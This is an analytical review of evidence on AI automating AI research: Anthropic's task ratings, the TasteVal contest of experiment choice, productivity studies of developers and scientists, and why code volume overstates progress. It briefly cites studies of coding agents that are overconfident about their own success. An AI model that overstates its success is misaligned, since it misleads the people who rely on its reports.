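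Levels 3 and 4 of Epoch AI's scale matter most here. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

Favaro and Wright (2026) applied this scale to their own company, Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Its AI, Claude, then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each one a level.

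In August, AI did 26% of research work with only high-level supervision (level 4), up from 1% in March. None of the work was at level 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where AI did large parts of the work while people still made the decisions.

The models described earlier give very different results depending on whether that middle group counts as automated. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity by a factor of at most 1.8 if α is 26%, and at most 100 if α is 90%. Neither figure is right, because a level 3 task may need only a little human time but can't be finished without it.

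The ratings also have weaknesses. Claude judged its own share of the work, and Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't see whether people kept the decisions about research direction or routine chores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could have helped, since METR had a high level of access. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

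Anthropic's hiring also suggests what it finds scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation skills. Junior technical positions also make up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour that an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half the week to read everything their agents produced. As with code review, the shortage is partly one of attention rather than talent, and Anthropic's staff have begun to build tools for monitoring agents.

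People also still do better than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. Chan and colleagues take this from the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, and add that these tasks take experienced researchers hours or days. One of Owen's interviewees explained in 2024 that some debugging is so hard because the program runs normally but gives wrong results. The researcher first has to notice that the results are wrong and then think of possible causes, whereas after a crash the error message shows where to look. The people who beat GPT-6 Astra were experienced researchers, but nothing suggests that they had to be among the best in the field.

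### A contest in choosing experiments

In June 2026, Anthropic's staff still thought that people had better research taste than AI. Four months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on one part of research taste. It gave both the same research problems and measured how well each chose experiments and learned from the results.

The eight problems are secret so that future models can't learn the answers. They include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar problem that they had not used. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error across the nine languages. Each language counts equally, even though the pool has 1.47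 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher must decide how to filter out spam, how much of the budget to give each language, and how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu text.

The contest separates these decisions from programming. The contestant, human or AI, describes an experiment in general terms. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI processor) and reports the results. The contestant reads the report and designs the next experiment. One AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports that contain suggestions or interpretation. The coding agent is not told whether the contestant is a person or a model.

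Each contestant could use up to 40 hours of processor time over a 120-hour period. They saw their scores on one set of data, while a hidden set determined the final result.

The 24 experts had done research related to their problem and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the models were measured against the best attempt.

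Jaffe and Sherburn define this part of research taste as efficiency with computing time:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs to reach a score / processor hours the model needs to reach it

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure compares the final results directly, on a scale where a crude solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table gives both measures for some of the 20 models tested.

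| Contestant | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. The model cost an average of $282 per run, including the processor, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, because the results varied greatly across only eight problems. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 include 1, so either could be slightly worse than the experts.

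The two columns differ so much because progress slows during a run, so a modest advantage in quality can produce a large multiplier. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.91 at 20 hours to 1 at 40 hours. A model that scores 10% higher at every moment reaches 1 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. Getting each improvement in half the time is valuable to a company with plenty of routine ones to find, but the 14% is more relevant if the company needs a result that its current researchers would not reach at all.

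### How fast the models improved

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, but the 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the increase could be anywhere from fivefold to 130-fold.

By contrast, the quality of the final result doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. So the faster trend is evidence that models have become much quicker at finding good solutions, but not that the solutions have improved at the same rate.

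The timing of the interviews affects how much weight to give them. Field and colleagues finished theirs in September 2025, when GPT-5 was a current model. On TasteVal, an expert needed only about an eighth of GPT-5's computing time to match its results. An interviewee who said then that AI lacked taste was right about the models of the day, at least for choosing experiments on a well-defined problem. A year later, the claim was no longer true for that kind of taste.

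### How strong were the experts?

TasteVal compared models with good professionals. It had 24 experts and eight problems, so the standard for each problem was the best of three attempts on average, and the best of three will on average beat about 75% of attempts by similar people. That is a demanding standard for ordinary research work. But the argument about top researchers concerns the few dozen people behind the field's biggest advances, and the result shows little about how a model would compare with them.

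The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. They had to work through an unfamiliar system, and the monitor rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions per run in the best expert attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had left out details. Rejections used no processor time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the rules, so this probably made little difference to the multiplier. It matters more that the experts weren't allowed to use AI, as an expert in 2026 normally would, so the contest doesn't show whether a person working with AI would beat AI alone.

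The models were also handicapped, because Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of them and spent about a thirtieth as much per run on them as on the experts. When they made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%. The model began to write down numerical predictions before each experiment and list the conditions for stopping it early.

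### Knowing what a result means

Even on these problems, the experts were better at deciding whether a result was significant. Two training runs with the same settings can give slightly different scores because training is partly random. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

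This weakness probably didn't lower the models' TasteVal scores much, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed problems with quick and precise scoring. In research with noisier measurements, a team that doesn't check can spend months building on an improvement that was only due to luck. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies of coding agents that were overconfident about their own success, even on tasks with clear criteria.

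Real research often has no ready-made score. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems and told the models only in general terms what they would be judged on. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

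With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts also had the scores when they set the standard, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts who didn't have them. Still, losing the score appears to halve a model's efficiency, and it might hurt people less. If researchers keep an advantage in designing measurements, they would be most useful at the start of a project, when the team decides what counts as success.

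OpenAI's debugging tasks and TasteVal may also differ in how easily people can tell whether they are succeeding. In TasteVal, a bad experiment produces a bad score, and the contestant can try something else. In the debugging tasks, someone looking for the cause of a strange result may have to rule out many explanations before any number improves.

### Are the experts more original?

People often say that AI lacks novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 final solutions from 18 models into four categories. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines known methods in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of a known method, and an "invented" one contains something not found in the literature.

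The classifier labelled none of the 540 AI solutions as invented. It also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones. But the experts didn't invent anything in their final solutions either. They tuned 20% of them, composed 72% and modified 8%. The more efficient AI runs contained more composed and modified solutions, so getting better at these problems meant adapting known methods more skilfully.

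This suggests that much AI research needs no inventions, and that AI can already compete with experts on that work. The contest is weak evidence about who would be better at inventing, because a contestant with 40 hours on one processor has little reason to risk time on an untried idea when combining known methods works well. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if further gains depend on inventions.

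### Judging ideas in advance

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the contest and asked models to predict each one's score from the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the best that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by late 2030. Their predictions are improving much more slowly than their efficiency. The experts did not take this test, so it doesn't show whether people predict better.

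*Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people directly. Chan and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. It is the most direct evidence against the view that people will remain better than AI at checking ideas. A model that predicts well would raise ρ in the search example, and it could screen thousands of ideas with the resources needed to test a few. But an idea that succeeds is not necessarily important. For example, a method may improve a benchmark score as predicted but be of no use a year later.

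Unlike predictions of an outcome, many research decisions have no right answer, at least not in time to help, so the only available standard may be the opinion of other researchers. Anthropic used researchers' opinions to build a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them. Models taking the test have to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time when it thought as long as possible, and guessing would give 50%.

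AI did worse than researchers on TASTE, but better in some situations when Wen and colleagues compared predictions with real outcomes. Both findings can be true, because researchers can agree and still be wrong, and a model that correctly disagreed with a common opinion would lose marks on TASTE. Choosing between whole proposals also involves judging whether the question is worth answering, which isn't needed to predict which method will score higher. With 92 pairs, the model's 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing.

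### Work without a score

Research also involves work that no score can guide, such as deciding which results matter. On TasteVal, models were worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the models could recognise an important finding.

In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and a score after every experiment shows whether the solution has improved. If a model relies too much on its first attempt, it can tell from the score when progress stops. There is no such score for writing a report on a set of results. If a model leaves out the most important finding, nothing in the data corrects the mistake, and asking the same model to check the report may not help because it can miss the finding again.

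Partial success also counts for less in such work. TasteVal gives credit for any improvement, but one serious omission can make an otherwise excellent report unusable, as in the O-ring model.

An AI company needs both kinds of work. AI could choose and run the 80 tests of mathematics data in the Olmo project, while a person notices that one result contradicts an assumption behind the whole recipe. That person might not need to be a top researcher, because any colleague who knows the recipe well might spot the contradiction. But the more experiments AI runs, the more results somebody has to look through to recognise the important one.

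### Choosing the problem

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing which problems to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on them. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not test how well models pick problems worth solving, and that their forecasts will be too fast if this ability improves more slowly.

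AI can already choose research problems in a limited sense. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops accept a lot of minor and preliminary work, so this falls far short of showing that AI can set a company's research agenda. In *rTaste*, agents decide for themselves what to test, but they start from a published paper that somebody has chosen for them. This is still closer to choosing a problem than TasteVal is.

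Researchers can also use past work to test strategic taste, as TastyBench and other tests do. They can ask a model which of several completed papers turned out to matter, or check whether its ideas resemble later successes. These tests are cheap to run, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. They also leave out projects that nobody tried, and seeing promise in such a project is a large part of what people admire in a great researcher.

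Long bets are the hardest to test. One of Owen's interviewees mentioned training methods that failed on small models but worked on large ones. A researcher who judged them by small experiments would have dropped them. All of TasteVal's experiments ran on one processor, and at Jaffe and Sherburn's prices the full 40 hours cost about $100. The contest therefore rewards methods that show results quickly at a small scale, and an unusual sense of what will work at a large scale would not help a contestant.

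A fair test of who chooses better long-term research directions would have to follow many real projects. Suppose 30% of the projects chosen by top researchers succeed, compared with 20% of those chosen by AI. A study would need nearly 300 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. No company runs that many large projects. If each took two years, newer models would have replaced the ones being tested long before the study finished.

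Nobody has shown whether AI is as good as top researchers at choosing problems or making long bets. The belief that people are better at both rests on researchers' opinions and on AI's weakness at related tasks, such as deciding whether a result is significant. Those opinions deserve some weight because researchers see many of AI's suggestions, but they rarely learn how the ones they rejected would have turned out.

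## Does AI help top researchers more than others?

While people still choose the research problems, they work with AI on nearly everything else, so it matters which researchers AI helps most. If it makes the best researchers far more productive, a few of them can support a much larger research effort. If it mainly helps weaker researchers catch up, more people can do the work that only a few can do now. Either would ease a shortage of top researchers. The shortage would stay just as severe only if AI helped neither group with the hardest tasks.

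### Measuring who gains

AI complements skill if skilled people gain more from it than others do, and substitutes for skill if they gain less. To find out, economists usually measure everyone's performance before AI arrives, give some people access, and fit an equation such as

performance = a + b · AI + c · skill + d · (AI × skill)

where AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for the rest. If d is positive, access is worth more to skilled people. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) applied a test of this kind to job applicants who could use AI to write cover letters. People who used to write generic letters improved more than people who already tailored theirs to the job, so d was negative.

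The sign of d can depend on whether performance is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software developers who adopted coding agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code. The table groups the developers by how many commits (saved changes to code) they made per week before adopting the agents. The last column is the product of the first two figures, so it is only approximate.

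| Activity before adoption | Commits per week | Percentage gain | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gain, but the most active ones added almost 15 times as many commits. The ratio of the most active group's commits to the least active group's fell from about 52 to 26, while the gap between them grew from 20 commits a week to 32.

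The speed of research depends most on the percentage gain in the top people's productivity. If their tasks are the only thing limiting output, making them 62% more productive at those tasks raises output by 62%, regardless of how much everyone else gains. But commits are a poor measure of productivity at such tasks, and the most active developers are not necessarily the best.

The result also depends on the task. If one person answers 50% of the questions on a test correctly and another answers 90%, an AI that gets 95% right can raise the first person's score by 45 percentage points but the second's by only 5. On a whole project, a skilled person can use the time saved to attempt something more ambitious, which a fixed task would not show. But whole projects are harder to compare because people choose different ones.

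### When weaker workers gain more

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

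Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the methods of the best agents to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents had little to learn from it. AI could likewise spread good research habits, such as repeating a training run to check the result, but it would help less with a problem that nobody has solved yet.

People may benefit from AI only while they use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem. According to the literature review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. In a later exercise without AI, the gap was only modestly smaller than at the start.

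Top performers may also gain less because they use AI less. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of customer-service agents used an AI tool for 39.3% of their work, while the highest-rated fifth used it for 18.3%. If each use helped everyone equally, access to the tool would still help the lowest-rated group about twice as much. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) therefore estimates the effect of using the tool separately from the effect of having access to it.

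### When stronger performers gain more

Skill matters more when AI's advice can be wrong. The same literature review covers a five-month experiment that gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10% worse. Both groups had the same adviser, so the difference probably came from what they asked and which advice they followed.

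Some research on programmers also suggests that AI helps experienced people more. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the public work of about 100,000 American developers up to the end of 2024. For senior developers, going from no AI to having it write 29% of their code was associated with 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no clear gain, although they used AI more. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot AI's mistakes, but did not measure this.

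This seems to conflict with the large gains of the least active developers in the table, but Daniotti and colleagues group developers by seniority, while the table's groups are based on activity. A veteran who rarely publishes code would be in both the senior group and the least active group. The agents in the table also came out after Daniotti and colleagues' data ended. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that junior developers appear to benefit more, while results for senior developers range from gains to losses.

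Experience may matter more with agents than with earlier tools, because the user has to describe a whole piece of work and judge the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Novices at the task had 15% of their sessions end in success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Overall, experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If AI research works the same way, competent researchers can direct agents almost as well as top ones.

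These figures measure how often users succeed with AI, which doesn't show who gains most from it, since experts would presumably succeed more often without it too. Claude also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on people who knew their work extremely well. METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects used in the trial. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed,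 the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. So when a company asks its best researchers how much AI speeds them up, they may be wrong even about whether it does.

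The trial included no beginners, so it can't show that AI helps experts less than beginners, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. A developer who has worked on a project for five years also knows its code thoroughly, and might well have saved time by using AI on unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and the true gain probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they left out tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

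One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to 20, but a trial that leaves out the 20-hour task would show no gain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Knowing when to use AI may therefore be a valuable skill, but the estimates don't show whether the best developers have more of it.

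### Scientists by career stage

The largest comparison of scientists, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025), covers 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. It identified those who began to use more of the words that became common after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 they published 72% more papers than similar researchers. The figure was 82% for people within seven years of their first publication and 64% for more senior ones.

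Senior researchers could easily still gain more in absolute terms. A senior researcher who would otherwise publish three papers a year would gain 1.9, while a junior one who would otherwise publish 1.5 would gain 1.2. Much of the benefit also seems to come from making it easier to write in English, because output rose by 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English and by 57% in English-speaking ones. And career stage is a weak guide to talent, since some of the best researchers are young.

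It is also unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), criticised an earlier study that dated each scientist's adoption of AI from their first paper with signs of AI writing. By definition, scientists have no such paper in the month before that date, so their output that month looks unusually low and seems to rise afterwards. The critics found a similar rise when they chose at random which papers to mark as showing signs of AI writing. The original researchers replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the link between AI use and output remains when they use methods without this flaw. Filimonovic and colleagues did not date adoption this way, but their estimate could still be too high, because an author who publishes more after 2022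 has more chances to use one of the telltale words.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

For about six months, one paper appeared to answer this question directly for scientists. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company who had received an AI tool that proposed new materials. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

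The gains were supposedly very unequal. The output of the top scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little. The paper attributed this to AI taking over much of the work of coming up with candidates, which left people to choose among them. The best scientists recognised the promising ones, while the others wasted time testing bad ones. *Nature* covered the results, and economists discussed them widely.

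In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not disclose the details of its review, citing student privacy. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university.

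When the paper was withdrawn, three conclusions lost their support: that AI had greatly increased invention in a large industrial laboratory, that it had widened the gap between top scientists and the rest, and that this happened because top scientists were better at judging AI's suggestions. The last may still be true, and Daniotti and colleagues propose much the same explanation for programmers. But they offer it only as a possible reason for a pattern in commits, while the withdrawn paper claimed to have observed it among scientists at work. Older arguments that AI makes scientific judgement more valuable are weaker if they rely on the paper, but its withdrawal is not evidence for the opposite view.

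### Which part of the job AI takes over

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain how the same technology can make some experts more valuable and others less so. They assume that each worker must do all of a job's tasks except those that machines can do. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

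Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks no longer had to do basic bookkeeping and spent more time solving problems. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
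| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers needed fewer of them.

The distinction helps explain the AI studies. The customer-support assistant did the hard part of the job, which is working out what to tell the customer, so the best support workers lost some of their advantage. Coding agents write the code, but people still specify the work and check it, which may favour those with more experience.

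In AI research, a task can be the simple part of one job and the hard part of another. Writing fast code for AI chips is a chore for a research director but the main skill of a specialist engineer. An agent that writes such code gives the director more time for harder decisions and lets less specialised people do much of the engineer's job. If AI also chooses the experiments, the director's expertise probably loses value too, even if research speeds up.

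### Evidence on AI researchers themselves

There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI helps top AI researchers more than ordinary ones. The closest studies compare experienced programmers with beginners, not exceptional programmers with good ones. In the first version of their paper, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) left the effect on elite programmers to future research. TasteVal can't provide this evidence because its experts had to choose experiments without AI's help.

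An AI company could run the missing trial by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on its researchers' projects, but it has few top researchers. If it ran one trial on top researchers and another on ordinary ones, each the size of METR's first one and with equally variable results, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 26 percentage points either way. Many researchers would also refuse to work without AI, as METR's developers did. They might accept a trial that randomly gave them either the newest model or last year's, which would at least show which group benefits more when AI improves.

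## Why have big gains on some tasks brought smaller gains overall?

### From code to released software

Developers who adopt AI coding tools write far more code but release only a little more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers through each stage of their work. A developer saves changes as commits and groups them into a pull request, which colleagues check before merging it into the project. The team later packages the project as a release, a numbered version for users. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

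| Measure | Output with AI as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People often adopt a tool as they start a big project, when they would have been busier anyway, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Amdahl's law shows how this could happen. If writing code took a quarter of the time needed for a release and became 17 times as fast, the number of releases would rise by a factor of about 1.3.

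In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The pattern in the table implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. If the tasks of AI research combined in the same way, a company that had automated 90% of them could reach at most about 22 times the capacity of its human staff.

However, this estimate attributes the whole decline to complementarity. AI may write longer code for the same job. Developers may put more features into each release instead of releasing more often, or use AI for experiments they never meant to release. Any of these would make the estimate of σ too low.

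Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. In most of them, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not. A larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Total use could also stay flat if people switched to apps that suited them better, though the rise in apps with almost no users makes this less likely.

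### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's 802 developers. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

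AI probably did not cause all of this increase. Judging by comparisons with colleagues in the same month, developers who used AI at the company's April 2026 level produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, much faster than the number of pull requests.

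The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Working longer explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and his colleagues take these findings as evidence that developers did not just game the target, though the findings don't measure how useful the extra code was.

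Someone also had to review the code. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company let AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. When people did review changes, they more often approved them without commenting.

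Human review did not set a hard limit, because the company changed its rules about who had to review what. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But the reversal rate doesn't measure how hard the code is to maintain or count bugs that appear much later.

The company's results are consistent with the small rise in releases, because they cover merged pull requests but not whether the code reached customers. Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain in merged pull requests.

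### Scientists' untested ideas

Scientists in other fields report a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

Research can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 12 ideas a year and test 10. With AI, it thinks of 30 and tests 15. Its backlog now grows by 15 ideas a year instead of 2, although it is testing 50% more. The growing backlog shows that testing hasn't kept up with ideas, but it doesn't measure the pace of discovery. It may also contain many ideas that aren't worth testing, since AI makes them easy to produce.

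Physical experiments are one likely constraint on overall gains. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. AI research has less of this problem because its experiments run on computers.

Another explanation is that scientists use AI for only part of their work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research use. Faster writing helps with papers but doesn't produce the results they report. If scientists start using AI for more of their work, the overall gain could rise even if the models don't improve.

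### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

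Gains on single tasks can be much larger than the overall gain. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

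OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers who ran experiments each ran more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power.

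OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. An agent's workday is also a poor measure of research, since eight hours of running time may produce a week's worth of human work or nothing useful.

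In one case, agents did remove an obstacle. Researchers used to ask other teams for technical help when their experiments broke. They now ask less often, and one team has replaced its help sessions with work on improving its systems. The amount of code involved may understate the value of the time saved, because a broken experiment can delay everything that depends on it.

### Why code volume overstates research progress

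Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The researcher then finishes projects about 1.5 times as fast, even if all the new code is as good as the old. Lines of code would rise eightfold only if the researcher spent as much time coding as before, and the extra code would still need ideas, computing power and someone to interpret the results.

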